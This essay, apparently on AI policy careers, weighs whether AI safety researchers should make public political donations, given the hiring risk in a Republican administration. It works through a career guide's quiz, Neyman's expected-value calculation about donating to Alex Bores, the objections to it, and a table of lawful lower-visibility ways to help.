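For AI jobs, the evidence about donations is mostly hearsay. The career guide repeats a story about someone who lost a fairly important political appointment over a $25 gift to Hillary Clinton years earlier. It reports many similar stories about political posts but none about the civil service. It cites someone working in government who thinks donations matter little for technical jobs below the leadership level.

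The best-documented AI case did not involve donations. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its office for testing frontier models. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). If his ties to Anthropic were the reason, a record with no political donations would not have helped him.

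### Why a very small gift can be the worst choice

Much of the harm to a donor's career may come from having any donation on record, however small, while the good a donation does grows with its size. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* reports that several people in AI governance described colleagues accidentally ruling themselves out of policy jobs with gifts under $10. By Eric Neyman's launch-day estimates, a $3 gift would have raised Bores's chance of winning by about one in 2.8 million. A student who gives $3 in response to an email may not know that they will later want a policy job.

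The career guide sets a higher minimum, advising against political donations for people who would give less than $500 in a year. It tells students who are unsure of their plans, and anyone seriously considering a policy career that might include work in a Republican administration, to give nothing. It makes an exception for people who would otherwise give at least $10,000 over two years and don't want a political appointment under a Democrat, saying they could give only to Republicans.

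Larger gifts hurt the donor somewhat more. The guide estimates that giving Democrats more than $10,000 makes it about 20% harder to join the civil service under Trump, roughly the same handicap as lacking a security clearance. Giving to both parties doesn't restore neutrality. To make up for a past gift, a donor would need to show a believable change of views and give the other side about five times as much.

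For everyone else, the guide has a quiz. Under its scoring, anyone with at least 11 points should avoid giving to Democrats because they would be an unusually good fit for a Republican administration. A 30-year-old American citizen who could get a security clearance, would accept a job under Trump, works well across party lines, has spent two years at a large AI company and is reliable and productive scores exactly 11. Being publicly associated with AI safety subtracts a point, which would lower that person's score to 10 and make a donation acceptable. The guide's author, who has a technical background, calls the scoring "kind of silly" but thinks it works better than half an hour of unaided thought. The author consulted about seven policy people, who often disagreed about whether the bar was too high or too low.

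### Neyman's calculation

Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, tried to weigh the career cost directly against the benefit. His method uses two numbers that donors estimate for themselves:

- *p* is the probability that the donor will want to try for a job in the federal government.
- *r* is the good the donor would do in government, as a fraction of the good done by electing Bores.

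He measured both sides in thousandths of a Bores victory. He estimated that $7,000 given on launch day was worth 0.7 of these units, then tripled this to about 2 because someone willing to give to Bores would probably also give to similar candidates later.

On the cost side, he put the chance that the current or a future administration would discriminate over donations at 50%. If one did, he thought the donation would cost a technical researcher a job they would otherwise have got 20% of the time, and a governance researcher 40% of the time. Multiplying gives a 10% chance of losing the job for technical researchers and 20% for governance researchers. The expected loss, in the same units, is therefore:

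technical researcher: 10% × *p* × 1,000*r* = 100*pr*

governance researcher: 20% × *p* × 1,000*r* = 200*pr*

A technical researcher should donate if *p* × *r* is below 2%, and a governance researcher if it is below 1%, because the expected loss is then smaller than the benefit of 2.

At the high ends of Neyman's ranges, a typical technical safety researcher has a 10% chance of seeking a federal job and would do 3% as much good there as Bores would in Congress. Multiplying these figures gives 0.3%, well under the 2% threshold. The donation loses 0.3 units and gains 2, so this researcher should give.

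For a governance researcher with the same *r* but a 50% chance of seeking a federal job, the product is 1.5%, above the 1% threshold. The expected cost is 3 units, so this person should keep the money. Neyman thought the decision was close for a typical governance researcher.

The thresholds are lower for smaller gifts, because Neyman assumed that a smaller donation does proportionally less good but the same harm to the donor's career. He thought *p* × *r* was about 0.1% or 0.2% for a typical safety researcher. At those values, a gift of $350 to $700 breaks even, which is close to the career guide's $500 minimum.

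Measuring everything in Bores victories means a donor doesn't need to know how dangerous AI is, but it makes the answer depend on how much good Bores would have done. If Neyman overestimated that tenfold, the technical researcher's *r* rises from 3% to 30%, the product becomes 3%, and the advice reverses. By April 2026, a donation to Bores was about a quarter as effective as it had been on launch day, but it left the same public record. Neyman wrote that he was very uncertain about the calculation and would hate for it to harm anyone.

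Someone who gave $1,000 to a Democrat in 2022 has already taken on much of the career risk, so Neyman thought even the head of an important safety team with that record should probably donate. He also guessed that giving to Democrats carried a 1–2% chance of preventing a permanent resident from becoming a citizen.

### Whether the fears are exaggerated

Marcus Abramovitch, replying to Neyman, called effective altruists "far too paranoid" about the risks of donating publicly. He argued that hardly anyone looks up donations, that a gift to a candidate who took AI risk seriously is easy to defend, and that people forget. JD Vance, for example, became Trump's vice president after once calling him "America's Hitler."

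A commenter, Dicentra, replied that this advice was irresponsible for anyone who might enter government. People working in government had told Dicentra that the administration was illegally checking applicants' records of support for Democrats. Dicentra had also looked up other people's donations, though not for hiring. Abramovitch then softened, by "maybe 20% or so", his claim that nobody checks, but still said that people overestimate their chances of moving into government, especially within three years.

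The Examiner's report contradicts Abramovitch's original claim on political appointments. Vance's case is also a poor guide for a junior applicant, who won't have years to make amends through public loyalty. Abramovitch's later point is stronger. In Neyman's model, a low *p* makes the career cost small even if the government checks every donation, and most technical researchers never apply for a federal job.

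### When many specialists make the same choice

Neyman's *r* assumes that everyone else's decisions stay the same. If plenty of qualified people have no donations on record, losing one of them to a donation does little harm, because the next candidate is nearly as good. So each can reasonably decide to give. But if nearly all of them give to Democrats, a Republican administration that screens for donations may find hardly any AI safety specialists it is willing to hire.

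Public donations may already have kept people out of political posts. According to policy people cited in the career guide, some important posts are hard to fill because the best candidates for them have all given to Democrats. Yet if every specialist declined to donate, politicians who champion AI safety would have less help against the industry's super PACs.

The guide proposes that only the people best suited to government refrain from donating. It estimates that one to five people will be needed in senior AI roles that demand deep knowledge of the risks, and that a selective government is very unlikely to need more than 40. Forty is about 5% of the people it classes as qualified, so the other 95% could donate. The plan depends on people judging their own suitability accurately. The guide also suggests that donors who prefer one party give only to that party, which would leave some specialists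 acceptable to each.

A group's political donations can affect colleagues who gave nothing. When Anthropic went to court in 2026 to reverse its blacklisting from federal contracts, Fox News highlighted the company's Democratic connections, including its new policy chief's work in the Obama administration. Critics could use a long list of employees' donations to Democrats in the same way. According to the career guide, public ties to effective altruism or AI safety may already be a bigger obstacle to government work than party affiliation, and this was also true under President Biden.

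### Less visible ways to help

People who want to keep their names out of the donor records have a few lawful options.

| Way of helping | What becomes public |
|---|---|
| Giving a campaign more than $200 in a cycle | Name, address, employer, occupation, date and amount |
| Giving a campaign $200 or less | Possibly nothing, but a payment platform may list the gift |
| Giving a super PAC or party more than $200 in a year | The same details as for a campaign |
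| Giving to a 501(c)(4) group or a charity | Usually nothing |
| Giving a campaign up to $50 in cash anonymously | Nothing |
| Volunteering | No entry in the donor records |

Giving through a friend is not one of them, because using another person's name to get around the rules is illegal.

Volunteering avoids the donor database, but people can still find out about it. The personnel officials who spoke to the Washington Examiner counted past work for Trump's opponents against applicants, and they searched social media, where a photograph from a campaign event might appear. Giving to a 501(c)(4) group is more private, but the career guide estimates that in most cases it helps a particular candidate less than a fifth as much as giving directly. A $7,000 donation to such a group would therefore usually help the candidate less than $1,400 given directly.
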